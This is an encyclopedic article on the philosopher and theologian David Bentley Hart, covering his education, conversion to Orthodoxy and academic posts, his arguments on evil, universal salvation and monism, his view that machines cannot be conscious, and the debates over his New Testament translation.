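# David Bentley Hart: life, books and the path to his writing on mind and machines

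## Education, conversion and academic posts

David Bentley Hart (born February 20, 1965) is an American philosopher, Eastern Orthodox theologian, translator, essayist and fiction writer. Much of his philosophical work concerns the mind and its place in nature. He consistently argues against materialism (which he also calls physicalism), the view that everything real, including the mind, is physical or fully explained by the physical. He defends classical theism, the view that God is the source of all being rather than one being among others, and is unchanging and without parts. His scholarly training is largely in patristics, the study of the early Christian writers known as the Church Fathers, whom he began reading as a teenager.

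People who argue about artificial intelligence cite Hart for his view of the mind. He holds that matter alone cannot produce thought or experience, so a computer, which is only an arrangement of matter, cannot produce them either, however fluently it writes. He made this argument for general readers in *The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine *Psyche*. He wrote that anyone inclined to fear the technology should do so "not because it is becoming conscious, but because it never can", since a thing without consciousness has no conscience and nobody could plead with it. His long philosophical dialogue *All Things Are Full of Gods* followed in 2024. *One to Zero*, a review in *The New Atlantis*, contrasted the book with the computational theory of mind, which holds that the brain is a kind of organic computer. The reviewer granted that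 chatbots able to handle language had made that theory look more plausible.

### Maryland

Hart grew up in Howard County, Maryland, in a mostly Anglican family whose ancestors had reached the state in 1634. One of his two older brothers became a writer and the other the rector of an Anglican parish in North Carolina. Hart told Peter Wehner in a New York Times interview, *The Reason I'm Not an Atheist...* (2026), that he had been a high church Episcopalian as a boy. The Episcopal Church is the main American branch of Anglicanism, and its "high church" wing is more ceremonial and closer to Catholic practice.

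Hart did not come from privilege, as James Mumford (2014) noted in a profile for the British magazine *Standpoint*. He learned Latin and Greek at Wilde Lake High School, a state school, which he left in 1982 with a National Merit Scholarship. He took up French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian and modern Greek outside the curriculum. The school also had its pupils read a good deal of H. L. Mencken, the Baltimore journalist famous for his invective, whom Hart has blamed for his own pleasure in abusing opponents at length.

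Hart took a BA in interdisciplinary study at the University of Maryland, combining classics, history, world literature, religious studies and philosophy. He learned to read Chinese and Sanskrit on the side. For a while he considered going into Native American studies, and worked on spoken Cheyenne.

Hart describes his command of languages more modestly than Mumford, who called him fluent in all six of the modern ones he had taught himself. In *David Bentley Hart on Reason, Faith, and Diversity in Religious Thought* (2023), a Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Hart called his Russian lousy but competent. He said he envied people who pick up a language by ear, because he has to master the grammar on paper before he can speak. Besides European languages, he listed Hebrew, Syriac, Sanskrit, Pali and classical Chinese, with Japanese still in progress. He mostly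 uses these languages for reading, and he told Cowen that when he writes Christian theology, he is happy to draw on Vedanta, a family of Hindu philosophical schools, if it clears up a question.

### From Anglican to Orthodox

Hart joined the Eastern Orthodox Church at twenty-one, in 1986 or early 1987. According to Mumford, the theology of the Church Fathers drew him in. Hart has also credited *The Orthodox Way* (1979) by Kallistos Ware, an English convert who later became an Orthodox bishop. When Hart read it in his teens, he had already encountered the writings of the Eastern Fathers, but he had not yet heard anyone explain Orthodoxy in terms that made sense to an Anglican.

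When Cowen asked him about the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Hart gave a more philosophical possible reason for his conversion. Heidegger held that the modern West has come to treat the whole world as a stock of resources. Hart takes this account seriously, though he does not accept all of it, and he said that someone who takes it seriously might well be drawn to a tradition in which the entire cosmos takes part in a sacred mystery. He sees deification, the union of creatures with God, as the heart of Orthodox thought, and he likes the old image of the universe as a burning bush that shines with God's glory and is not consumed. Hart was fifty-eight when he said this and had converted at twenty-one. No one had asked him the question before, and he was not sure there was any connection between Heidegger's account and his conversion.

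He was more definite about doctrine. Cowen wanted to know where Orthodoxy parts from Catholicism in its basic ideas, leaving the papacy aside, and Hart named three differences:

- Orthodoxy has no notion of inherited guilt. Human beings are born estranged from God, but they are not born guilty. Hart traces the Western idea to mistranslation and to the late writings of Augustine.
- It has no theology of predestination, the teaching that God chooses beforehand whom to save. Catholicism keeps the doctrine, he allowed, without defining it strictly.
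- Grace, in the East, is simply a word for how God deals with creatures. Western theology came to treat it as an extraordinary gift set over against nature. For the Orthodox, Hart said, creatures are already turned toward God by nature, and it is the separation that is unnatural.

Cowen had asked for as few dimensions as possible, and a Catholic theologian would want to qualify all three, but they show what Hart thought he was gaining. If nature already leans toward God, the natural and the spiritual are much less distinct than most modern people suppose, and much of Hart's later philosophy depends on that view.

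Hart does not much like the word "convert." He told Wehner that it probably doesn't suit him, because he had moved from one kind of Christianity to another and had never had a gift for churchly piety in either.

### Degrees and posts

After Maryland, Hart went to Cambridge for an MPhil in theology. He then earned an MA and a PhD at the University of Virginia, according to *David Bentley Hart*, a profile from Georgetown's Berkley Center. Robert Louis Wilken, a historian of early Christianity, sat on the committee for his 1997 doctoral dissertation in religious studies, "Beauty, Violence, and Infinity: A Question Concerning Christian Rhetoric". Hart reworked the dissertation into his first major book, *The Beauty of the Infinite* (2003).

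Hart's articles from these years are typical of a patristics scholar and include two on the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa, from 2001 and 2002. In 1996, before finishing his doctorate, he had published an essay on a less expected subject, matter and monism in *Paradise Lost*, in *Milton Quarterly*. Monism is the view that all reality is fundamentally one. Almost three decades later, Hart returned to Cambridge to argue for a Christian version of it.

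His first teaching posts were at Virginia, the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, Duke Divinity School, and Loyola College in Baltimore. A biography from the publisher Hachette Australia lists all four and mentions only his books of 2003 and 2005, so he had probably taught at all of them before his next book came out in 2007. His later posts were temporary and more prestigious. He held visiting chairs at Providence College in Rhode Island (the Robert J. Randall Chair in Christian Culture) and at Saint Louis University (the Danforth Chair in Theological Studies, for the academic year 2014–15).

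In 2015 he moved to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study (NDIAS), a residential research institute at the Catholic university in Indiana. Biographies often say only that he became a Templeton Fellow there in 2015, which can make a one-year fellowship sound like a standing position. The institute's own page, NDIAS's *David Bentley Hart*, breaks the period up:

- 2015–16: Templeton Fellow, with a project called "Mind and Nature, Soul and Machine".
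- 2016–17: Director's Fellow, with a project called "Emergence and Formation: The Limits of Mechanism". A separate NDIAS list of that year's fellows narrows this to the spring of 2017 and keeps the earlier project title.
- 2017–18: assistant director in charge of undergraduate research assistants.

In the first of those years, NDIAS held a two-day colloquium on consciousness, *Mind, Soul, World* (2016). The project titles indicate that Hart was working on souls and machines well before the chatbots of the 2020s created commercial interest in his views on them.

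In a December 2022 letter, Hart wrote that the fellowship was over and that he was now a "Collaborative Scholar" in Notre Dame's departments of Theology and German. Some biographies, including the Project on Lived Theology's *David Bentley Hart*, attach the newer title to the institute instead of the two departments. He still seems to hold the position, since the Center for Process Studies' *David Bentley Hart*, which includes his 2024 book, describes it in the same words as his letter.

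He returned to Cambridge in April and May 2024 to give the Stanton Lectures, a long-running series in the philosophy of religion. He spoke on five days under the title "The Light of Tabor: Notes Toward a Monist Christology" (Christology is the theological study of who Christ was), and the lectures became a book the following year.

### How much he has written, and what he prefers to write

Counts of Hart's books vary. Cowen's programme gave nineteen in March 2023, and three years later Wehner gave more than thirty. Going by publication dates, Hart published twenty-two books of his own between 2003 and 2026, including two children's books written with his son Patrick. He has also published three translations, two of them with a collaborator. That makes twenty-five, excluding his dissertation and an anthology of Christian socialist writing due in May 2027. The same method gives nineteen for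 March 2023, so Cowen's figure was right and Wehner's looks too high. Hart's shorter pieces can't be counted precisely. Around 2017, NDIAS put the number at over 450, in academic journals such as *Modern Theology* and in newspapers and magazines such as *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2023 Cowen said there were over a thousand.

Hart attributes the range of his writing to taste, though his career of short appointments, with no department to hold him to one field, might also seem to explain it. In a 2025 newsletter essay, *Guède (Sextidi), 26 Pluviôse, CCXXXIII*, titled with its date in the French Revolutionary calendar (14 February), he wrote that he takes no great pleasure in writing theology and has never called himself a theologian. He said he puts far more of himself into fiction, literary essays and pieces about baseball, followed by philosophy, with debates about dogma and scripture last.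 He also conceded that he is often flippant and combative about the gravest subjects, unlike people naturally suited to theology.

A critic in Commonweal, the American Catholic magazine, argues that Hart has always gone back and forth between writing about Christianity as an insider and as an outsider, and that he has cared at least as much about restoring a sense of enchantment to the world as about Christian theology.

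### The "irreligious Christian"

His church has nonetheless sought his help. In 2017 Hart served on a special commission of theologians for Bartholomew I, the Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople, who ranks first in honour among Orthodox bishops. The commission helped write *For the Life of the World: Toward a Social Ethos of the Orthodox Church*, a statement of social teaching, and Hart co-wrote its preface. In February 2022 the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America invited him to preach in a series for Orthodox scholars.

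He has still been openly critical of the Orthodox Church. He signed a declaration against the "Russian world" teaching, which offers a theological justification for the invasion of Ukraine, and he told Cowen that the Russian church as an institution had become more or less a propaganda wing of the state. In the same conversation, he said that much of Orthodoxy in the United States is now "American evangelicalism plus saints and incense", because so many former evangelicals have joined and brought their assumptions with them.

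Hart describes his religious outlook most fully in the 2025 newsletter essay. The best name he could find for it was "irreligious Christian", by which he meant a believer with little or no natural aptitude for religious feeling, devotion or ritual. He distinguished this from the "religionless Christianity" of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor executed by the Nazis. Bonhoeffer's phrase was a moral call to live out one's faith in the world, and Hart thought his own condition nothing so admirable. Nor did he mean the "Christian atheism" of the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, since he believes literally that Jesus rose from the dead. He also feels awe, though seldom in church; he told Wehner that it tends to come to him outdoors. He has also spoken of an encounter on Mount Athos, the Greek monastic peninsula, at a time of spiritual despair. He could not describe it, and it did not make him a saint,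 but it convinced him that reality has a spiritual dimension.

Hart says he remains a Christian largely because of history, and he gave Wehner two reasons. The first is how the early Christians behaved after the crucifixion. The followers of other failed messiahs scattered, but these people soon claimed an experience that Hart finds hard to explain away by psychology or sociology. The second is that Jesus put the most wretched people in society at the centre of his concern, when the ancient world thought them worth little more than alms. A historian could accept that both facts are strange without concluding that anyone rose from the dead, and Hart offers them as what persuaded him rather than as a proof.

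Hart gives church authority little weight. He told Cowen that when faith and reason conflict, one should trust reason, because faith without reason is only an act of will. He counts moral intuition as part of reason, so a doctrine that revolts the conscience is already suspect to him. He holds his belief in God to the same standard. He told Wehner that he is not an atheist because the philosophical arguments against atheism are unanswerable, then corrected himself to say that at least the arguments for something beyond materialism are. The correction matters because a person can conclude that the mind is not physical and still not believe in God.

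## The theological books: beauty, evil, salvation and the unity of all things

Hart's theology relies heavily on moral intuition, which he counts as part of reason, and just as heavily on the old doctrine that God made the world from nothing. Most Christians accept that doctrine, but Hart draws far more conclusions from it than they do. In books published between 2003 and 2025, he argued that peace is more basic than conflict, that God has no use for suffering, that God will save everyone, and that nothing exists outside God.

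### Peace before conflict

*The Beauty of the Infinite* (2003) is largely a reply to Friedrich Nietzsche and to later French philosophers such as Gilles Deleuze and Jacques Derrida. As Hart reads them, they see the world as a struggle of forces in which order never lasts long and any difference leads to conflict. Hart took this charge from the English theologian John Milbank. According to First Things' *More on Hart, The Beauty of the Infinite*, Milbank held that these thinkers, despite their disagreements, share an "ontology of violence" (ontology is the theory of what it is to exist).

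Hart's own account starts with the Christian belief in God as a Trinity, three persons who differ without competing, so difference need not mean conflict. God creates the world from nothing, as a gift, with no enemy to defeat and no resistant material to force into shape. If so, peace came first, and violence is later damage to it. On this view, evil is a lack of good rather than a force of its own, much as blindness is a lack of sight.

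Hart does not claim to prove any of this from neutral premises. Gerard Loughlin (2007), in *Rhetoric and Rhapsody*, describes the book as a contest between two stories, with no third standpoint from which to judge them. Hart grants that neither Nietzsche's vision nor the Christian one is self-evidently correct, and calls the contest a "battle of tastes". Beauty matters so much to him because it can win people over to a story that cannot be proved.

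Some readers concluded that Hart had given up on argument. Hart (2007), in *Response to James K. A. Smith, Lois Malcolm and Gerard Loughlin*, said the misunderstanding was his own fault. He wrote that people always reason from inside some tradition but can still find objective truths. He added that all natural knowledge is already a faint knowledge of God, a claim that became more important in his later work.

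Loughlin complained that the tone of the book was far from peaceful. Hart conceded much of this, admitting to an overdeveloped taste for satire and regretting a passage about pacifists. Loughlin also asked why any creature would turn away from God if God gives only good. He did not expect a solution, but he thought that Christians who cannot explain evil should stop claiming to have a complete story that is better than every rival. Hart had little patience with this. He replied that God is present in the persecutor and in the victim, but not in the persecution, which exists only as a denial of God's presence. Hart was saying what he thinks evil is, but he did not explain how it could begin in a world where everything comes from a good God.

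### Suffering without a purpose

Hart responded to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 with an article in *The Wall Street Journal* five days later and a longer essay in *First Things* the following March. He then expanded them into a short book, *The Doors of the Sea* (2005). CASE's *Book Review* (2012) describes the book's first half as an attack on theories of "universal harmony", in which every disaster has its proper place in a larger plan.

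Hart's criticism extended to Christians who had tried to comfort people by seeing God's purpose in the wave. In the *First Things* essay, quoted in The American Conservative, he wrote that suffering and death, "considered in themselves, have no ultimate meaning at all." He thought Christians should find this liberating. If God needed children to drown to bring about some greater good, Hart would see no reason to worship him. He had some sympathy with unbelievers who were angry at God for the same reason. The Christian Century's article *The Doors of the Sea* quotes his praise for their "rage for justice", which he regards as Christian at its root, whether or not they know it.

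If God did not intend the wave, something has gone wrong with nature. Hart's explanation is the fall, the Christian teaching that creation has broken away from God. Earthquakes and death are far older than human beings, which is a problem for the usual version, in which two people disobey in a garden. Hart places the fall outside historical time, so that the universe has been damaged from its beginning. In an exchange from August 2022 reproduced by Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, a reader asked whether to favour this "atemporal fall". Hart said he certainly did, and that the Eden story was not originally about a fall at all, except as a myth about why life is miserable.

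Geology could not refute this view, but no evidence could support it either. The view also leaves Loughlin's question unanswered, because a free creature's turning from God is no easier to understand outside time than in Eden.

Hart puts more weight on how things end. In his 2007 reply he wrote of a Jewish child who choked to death in a gas chamber. He argued that unless God gives that child back, alive and in person, nobody should care about talk of our lives having meaning in God's sight. For him, the only adequate answer to innocent suffering is for God to undo it. An eternal hell would be suffering that God never undoes, so it is hard to see how Hart could have stopped at the 2005 argument.

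### *Atheist Delusions*

Before he wrote about hell, Hart published *Atheist Delusions* (2009), his best-known work of popular history. It appeared at the height of the New Atheism, a run of bestsellers by Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens and others who blamed religion for much of the world's cruelty. Hart answered that Christianity had changed what people were able to feel for one another. His main example, as a reviewer in Commonweal explains, is the Gospel scene in which Peter weeps after denying that he knows Jesus. Hart thinks an educated pagan would not have been moved by a fisherman's tears, and that we are moved because Christians taught the West to see full humanity in everyone. Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, awarded the book the Michael Ramsey Prize for theology in 2011. The agnostic philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Anthony Kenny on 'Atheist Delusions'*, called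 Hart the ablest recent advocate for God, but one quick to abuse his opponents. *Responding But Not Replying* (Doerksen, 2011) describes how Hart responds to the New Atheists without refuting their particular arguments. This is the more serious limitation, because even if he is right about every point of ancient history, Christianity could have improved people's morals and still be false.

### Why Hart thinks God will save everyone

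Hart came to universalism gradually, at least in print. In 2003 he declined either to endorse or to deny it. In *Atheist Delusions* he wrote that a literal, eternal hell would seem to reduce Christian claims about God's justice and love to nonsense. A reader of Hart's newsletter quoted this passage in 2022 against critics who thought he had suddenly abandoned his earlier beliefs. Michael McClymond, a historian of universalism who argued with him by email in 2015, recalls in The Gospel Coalition that Hart said Christianity would be self-evidently false if it required an eternal hell.

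The feeling behind this goes back to Hart's teens, when a legend about the desert monk Macarius troubled him. Birch (2020) retells it in *To Hell and back with David Bentley Hart*. Macarius meets the skull of a pagan priest, who says that the monk's prayers give the damned a little relief from the fire. Hart heard an Episcopal priest preach on the story as a parable of the faith, but to Hart it showed a monk far more merciful than the God he worshipped.

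*That All Shall Be Saved* (2019) turns this reaction into an argument. The central part has four steps:

1. God creates freely and from nothing. He does not need a world, and nothing outside him limits what he can make.
2. God therefore answers for how everything turns out. Human parents can say that events got out of hand, but a creator who knowingly set every condition cannot. In Hart's view, the end of the story reveals what God meant by creating and what God is like.
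3. A good God could not accept endless torment as part of that end, even for one person.
4. So if a good God created everyone, he will save everyone.

One of the book's two main questions, as quoted by Guyer in *David Bentley Hart has Written a Silly Book*, is whether a God of love could create a world in which eternal suffering is even possible, including suffering that people bring on themselves. Hart thinks it is no defense to say that God only risks some people being lost, because a gambler who stakes someone else's child is to blame whether or not he loses.

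The third step also depends on what "good" means. Believers often reply that God's goodness is beyond human understanding. Hart accepts that it exceeds ours, but he says the word no longer means anything if it can include what we would call infinite cruelty in anyone else. "Just" and "loving" would lose their meaning too, and Christians would be praising God in words they did not understand.

Hart believes in a temporary hell. He accepts that even Hitler will be saved, after however many ages of terrible purification that takes. He rejects the compromise in which God destroys the wicked, though he thinks it the most plausible reading of the New Testament apart from universalism. He also argues that no one can be excluded from salvation because people are partly made up of those they have loved. A mother in heaven whose son was in hell could be happy only if God erased her memory of him, and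 then she would no longer be quite the same person.

### Freedom

The defence of hell that Hart respects most is based on free will. On this view, God wants creatures to love him, but nobody can be forced to love, so he must allow them to refuse. Some may refuse for ever, and hell is how God respects their decision.

Hart replies that this misunderstands freedom. He follows an old tradition in which people are free when they understand what is good for them and can pursue it. Being able to choose between options is not enough, since a man who puts his hand in a fire because he believes it is water has hardly chosen freely. Anyone who wants something wants it because it seems good in some way. If God is goodness itself, then everyone who wants anything is already looking for God, however confusedly. A person can reject him only through ignorance, damage or some overpowering passion, and to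 that extent the choice is not free. Such a rejection cannot deserve eternal punishment or last once God has healed whatever caused it.

The theologian Karen Kilby, in Commonweal, called this a genuine challenge for Thomists, the followers of Thomas Aquinas, because they share most of Hart's assumptions about the will. Someone who does not share them can reject the argument more easily, since it fails if a person can see clearly that something is good and still refuse it, out of pride for example. Hart would say that such pride is itself a kind of blindness. A story about a particular sinner will not settle whether a fully clear-sighted refusal is possible, because each side can describe the sinner in its own way.

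Birch raises another worry, that Hart's idea of freedom resembles what political philosophers call positive liberty, the freedom to fulfil one's true nature. Isaiah Berlin warned that governments could use positive liberty to justify coercing people for their own good. Birch thinks the danger is smaller with Hart's idea, because God would know what is good for people, whereas governments only presume to.

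### The critics and Hart's answers

The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser objected on the basis of Matthew 25:46, where Jesus promises eternal punishment to some and eternal life to others in a single sentence. A reader commenting on Feser (2020), in *Review of Hart*, quoted the main objection, that if the punishment is not everlasting, neither is the reward. Feser added that Hart makes Christ more merciful only by making him incompetent, because Christ would have misled nearly everyone who heard him. Hart takes the Greek adjective translated as "eternal" to refer to an age rather than to endless time. A universalist can also base the permanence of heaven on other passages, such as Paul's hope that God will be "all in all". That weakens the first objection more than the second, because most Christians have understood the sentence as Feser does.

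Peter Leithart, a conservative Protestant scholar, raised a different problem in *Good God?* (Theopolis Institute, 2019). He wrote that Hart never defines "good" and barely looks at the Old Testament, where God floods the earth and orders the slaughter of the Canaanites. Leithart asked whether Hart thinks the God who does these things is good. He also asked, on behalf of Ivan Karamazov, who accuses God in Dostoevsky's novel, why a good God would permit even temporary misery, including the agonising purification that Hart expects.

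Hart (2019) answered within a week in *Good God?*, agreeing that his argument needs a stable meaning for "good" and saying that he had defended one in the book. He argued that if human beings cannot tell the difference between dying for others and massacring a city, they have no grounds for trusting any belief, including belief in the Bible. He also said that much of the Old Testament, taken literally, portrays a cruel storm god, and that the early Christians read such passages as allegory. OrthoChristian's *David Bentley Hart and Marcionism* took this as proof that his theology was not even Christian. The comparison with Marcion, a second-century teacher who rejected the Hebrew scriptures, is not quite fair, because Hart keeps those scriptures and rejects Marcion's literal reading of them.

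He did not answer the question about temporary misery. Leach (2020), in an otherwise admiring review, raised the same problem by asking why God made people able to sin if they do not need that ability to be free. This is probably the most serious objection to the book, because it uses Hart's own premises. The more firmly he insists that God is responsible for everything and that true freedom excludes sin, the harder it is to explain why there was ever any sin or pain. Hart hopes that God will put everything right, but he admits in the book that every child's death counts against God's goodness and that no answer will come until the end of all things.

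The book has eminent defenders. In an endorsement quoted by SSUC Edmonton's *Featured Book*, John Behr, an Orthodox scholar of the Church Fathers, called it "a brilliant treatment" of the promise that all will be saved and said it showed the opposing view to be inadequate, above all morally. Robert Louis Wilken, who was on Hart's dissertation committee, also praised it. Among other Orthodox reviewers, Michael Plekon (2020), in *David Bentley Hart, That All Shall Be Saved*, called Hart's books profound and masterful. David Ford, in *Response to Michael Plekon's review*, saw serious problems and thought an Orthodox association should not stay neutral about them.

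Hart told Leithart that he regards his argument as irrefutable and that no hostile reviewer had yet engaged with it. He had made it needlessly hard to engage with. Birch complains that Hart argues with unnamed philosophers whose work the reader cannot look up, and Kilby objects that he presents himself as a lonely hero when many theologians are universalists of some kind. Hart gives only a couple of pages to "hopeful universalism", the view of the Swiss theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar and others that Christians may hope for everyone's salvation without being certain of it. If Hart's four steps are sound, Christians can be certain, but anyone who finds one of the steps merely probable has good reason to hope without certainty, as Balthasar did.

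### Nothing outside God

The last idea, monism, grows out of the first. If God made the world from nothing, it contains nothing that did not come from God. Hart developed this thought in *You Are Gods* (2022), starting from a Catholic dispute about human nature. Many Thomists hold that human beings are by nature suited only to an indirect knowledge of God, such as a philosopher might have. They regard seeing God directly as a further goal, which God adds by grace.

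Feser, himself a Thomist, reviewed the book in Public Discourse and found two main arguments in it. Hart argues that if people were not already made for the vision of God, giving it to them would replace them with another kind of creature, as if someone "changed" a rabbit into a turnip. He also argues that any rational being wants to know the ultimate cause of things, so this knowledge must be its natural goal. Hart then goes much further, arguing that only what is already divine in some sense can be united with God, so human beings must have been divine in that sense all along. "God is all that is," he writes, and whatever is not God "exists as becoming divine".

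Feser answered the first argument by comparing human beings to a laptop. Its owner can install programs that nobody had thought of when the manufacturer built it, and it remains the same laptop. God could likewise give human beings a goal that was not built into them. Feser answered the second argument by saying that people may wonder what it is like to be a bat, but are not deprived because they can never find out. The bat is the better comparison, because a laptop has only the purposes people give it, while the dispute is about what a mind seeks by its own nature.

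Feser mainly accused Hart of pantheism, the belief that God and the world are the same thing. Hart says that creation follows inevitably from who God is. Feser asked how this differs from the way the Son comes from the Father in Christian teaching. If it does not differ, the world is as divine as Christ. Hart replied at length in his newsletter, where one reader protested that union with God is what people are made for, not a later addition. Unlike a simple pantheist, Hart holds that creatures depend on God for everything and that God does not depend on them. But his claim that creation is inevitable makes it harder for him to say that God could have done without a world.

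*The Light of Tabor* (2025), based on Hart's Cambridge lectures, applies monism to Christ. In 451 the Council of Chalcedon declared that Christ is one person with two natures, divine and human. Delport (2026) explains the difficulty that interests Hart. Theologians after the Council of Nicaea in 325 had drawn an ever sharper line between God and creatures, which made it hard to see how one person could be both. Hart's answer, which owes much to the Russian theologian Sergei Bulgakov, is that human nature is a finite expression of the divine, and Christ is the one human being in whom nothing separates the two.

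Delport, who has some doubts about Hart's treatment of rival theologians, considers the result a rigorous application of Christian orthodoxy. In *Book review* (2026), John Saxbee, a retired Anglican bishop, thinks it endangers the uniqueness of Christ. On Hart's account, Christ is unique because he fully realises what every human being is meant to become. Many Christians would say that Christ is a different kind of being from the rest of us, and Hart's account will not satisfy them.

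Whether this is still orthodox depends partly on who decides. Hart can appeal to Christian sources, including Gregory of Nyssa and the Eastern teaching on deification, and he claims that his monism follows from creation out of nothing. But he also says he would not mind the label "Vedantic Christianity", and he describes "orthodoxy" and "heresy" as ideological labels that the winners applied afterwards. Feser noticed that he still calls Thomists heterodox. This is inconsistent, but it does not make his monism false. Hart has said that *The Light of Tabor* will be his last continuous work of theology. Delport finds the same monism underlying his dialogue about the mind, *All Things Are Full of Gods*.

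## The New Testament translation and the essays

Hart published his translation of the New Testament, *The New Testament* (Yale University Press), in 2017, two years before his case for universal salvation. He had spent years translating passages very literally into English for his students. According to Luke Timothy Johnson's review in Commonweal, Hart took on the full text only after his editor promised him a free hand. Yale presented the translation as made "as if doctrine is not given". Hart meant to set aside later church teaching and translate only what the first Christian authors wrote.

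### Rough Greek into rough English

Hart distrusts translations by committee because the members have to compromise, but he thinks translators who work alone make many authors sound like one. He also thinks most of the New Testament's authors wrote badly. Garry Wills, in The New York Review of Books, collected some of his verdicts: Matthew is "rarely better than ponderous", John is "syntactically almost childish", and Revelation is "almost unremittingly atrocious". Hart kept these faults in his translation. He switches to the present tense when a Gospel writer does so halfway through a story, and he leaves Paul's sentences tangled where Paul lost control of them.

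He also dropped much of the usual church vocabulary. Christ became "the Anointed", the devil "the Slanderer", the church "the assembly" and a bishop "a supervisor". He kept the Greek *kosmos* as "cosmos", which Johnson found distracting. Hart replied in *Catastrophically Wrong*, a letter in Commonweal, that people now take "world" to mean the planet or human society, while the New Testament authors usually meant the entire universe, including angels, demons and the heavens. When Paul writes that Christ has conquered the powers on high, he means actual spirits, which the word "world" makes easy to overlook.

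John 1:1 and Matthew 25:46 show how much can depend on such choices. Hart's version of the first comes from the blog post *David Bentley Hart's New Testament on This Day in History* (2024), and his version of the second from a review by the English biblical scholar N. T. Wright, *The New Testament in the strange words of David Bentley Hart* (2018).

| Verse | King James Version | Hart, first edition |
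|---|---|---|
| John 1:1 | "In the beginning was the Word" | "In the origin there was the Logos" |
| | "and the Word was with God" | "and the Logos was present with GOD" |
| | "and the Word was God" | "and the Logos was god" |
| Matthew 25:46 | "these shall go away into everlasting punishment" | "these will go to the chastening of that Age" |
| | "but the righteous into life eternal" | "but the just to the life of that Age" |

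### John 1:1: "god" without a capital

Hart explains his version of John in a note at the back of the book, which a contributor to Sea Breeze's forum thread *Is Jesus the Creator?* quoted at length. He left *Logos* in Greek because philosophers had given it a meaning that "Word" cannot convey. Philo, a Jewish philosopher in Alexandria, used it for a secondary divinity between the highest God and the world.

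The small "g" is more contentious. John writes *ho theos*, literally "the God", in the second clause, but *theos* without the article in the third. According to Hart, Greek authors of the period generally kept *ho theos* for God in the fullest sense, and could use plain *theos* for any divine being, even a human being who had become divine. English has no equivalent distinction, so Hart used capitals to mark it.

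If Hart is right, John does not begin his Gospel by declaring that the Son is fully equal to the Father. That would explain why both the Arians, who denied this equality, and their opponents could quote the same verse in the fourth century. Hart does not side with the Arians. He thinks John deliberately saves the full title for chapter 20, where Thomas calls the risen Jesus *ho theos*. He also rejects "a divine being" as a translation, because Greek had an ordinary adjective for "divine" and John chose not to use it.

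The grammar does not settle the matter, because Greek nouns in this position usually lack the article anyway. Hart admits this, though he thinks the rule tends not to hold when an author is identifying one person with another. In Ancient Faith's *David Bentley Hart's The New Testament* (2018), an Orthodox priest objected on historical grounds that some first-century Jews already believed the God of Israel had a second person, whom they connected with "the Word of God" in the Hebrew scriptures. If John was drawing on that belief, his readers needed less Greek philosophy to understand him than Hart supposes.

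### Matthew 25:46: how long is an age?

The verse from Matthew ends Jesus's story of the last judgment, in which a king separates people as a shepherd separates sheep from goats. The disputed word is *aiōnios*, an adjective formed from *aiōn*, "age". Jews of the time distinguished the present age from an age to come, and Hart takes the adjective to mean "belonging to that coming age". He also translates *kolasis*, usually "punishment", as "chastening", because he thinks it meant corrective discipline.

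Hart describes the punishment as "of that Age" rather than "everlasting", so Jesus states when it happens but not how long it lasts. An everlasting punishment would contradict universalism. Hart's wording does not show that everyone will be saved, but with it the most obvious verse against the idea no longer rules it out.

Wright anticipated Feser's objection that the reward would then be temporary too. The priest at Ancient Faith, who has himself written against universalism, thought this worry misplaced. He defended "of the Age" as the more accurate translation and pointed out that even universalists believe life in the coming age will never end. A reader replied that an adjective need not keep the meaning of the noun it comes from. He argued that *aiōnios* came from a sense of *aiōn* related to permanence and that no Jew or Christian before about the third century used it to mean "of the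 age to come", and he offered a cash reward for a counterexample. He also cited Mark 10:30, where Hart has to write "in the Age to come, the life of that Age", which is nearly a tautology.

The reader is right about how words work, since only usage can show what *aiōnios* meant to Matthew. Wills, who does not believe in a permanent hell either, noticed that Hart accepts a different word, *aidios*, as unambiguously "eternal" where the Letter of Jude applies it to the imprisonment of fallen angels. Hart said that this concerned angels and not people, which Wills thought was a dodge. Hart could answer that Jude's usage shows early Christians had a clearer word, and that Matthew did not use it here.

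Hart later relied on his own translation in arguing for universalism. *Harrowing Hart on Hell*, a review in First Things, describes the New Testament's language about the last things as overwhelmingly positive, "at least in Hart's translation". Anyone who doubts his Greek has reason to doubt his biblical evidence, although his moral argument does not depend on it.

### Wright's criticism and Hart's reply

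Wright denied that the translation was either literal or free of dogma. One of his examples was "that one immediately departed", said of Judas leaving the Last Supper. He argued that the English is odd only because Greek uses pronouns differently, and that readers learn nothing about the first Christians from it. He made the same objection to "a Holy Spirit", where Hart adds "a" because the Greek has no "the". He also pointed out a clear mistake in Romans 8:12, where Hart left out a "not" and had Paul tell Christians that they are debtors to the flesh.

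As for dogma, Wright thought Hart's dislike of Augustine and of hell had affected his translation. In Luke 16 a rich man in torment sees the beggar Lazarus far off in Abraham's "bosom", an established Jewish expression. Hart puts Lazarus in Abraham's "vales", a more pleasant part of the same underworld. Wright said he did not object to Hart's universalist views, only to the attempt to find them in the New Testament.

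Hart answered within a day on an Orthodox blog. Christianity Today's *Translating the N. T. Wright and David Bentley Hart Tussle* (2018) describes the exchange. He was annoyed that Wright, who had published a competing translation in 2011, had reviewed his at all, and on the missing article he wrote, "Here I am right and Wright is wrong". His main defence was that different idioms reflect different ways of seeing reality, so replacing a Greek turn of phrase with natural English misleads people. This is a good defence of "cosmos", because replacing the word loses a belief about the universe, but a much weaker defence of "that one", which would not have struck a Greek speaker as strange.

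Hart sometimes departs from the literal Greek to suit his interpretation. In Galatians 2:16, he has Paul write that people are vindicated not by observing the law "but" by the faithfulness of Jesus. Johnson wanted "except" instead. In his letter Hart conceded that "except" is usually more literal, but said it would contradict nearly everything else in Galatians. In Acts 13:48, Hart also describes the new believers as "disposed" to the life of the Age, though the verb means that someone had appointed them to it. The priest at Ancient Faith, who, like Hart, rejects predestination, complained that Hart had decided for the reader a question the Greek leaves open. Both choices are defensible, but Hart cannot make them and also claim to have set doctrine aside.

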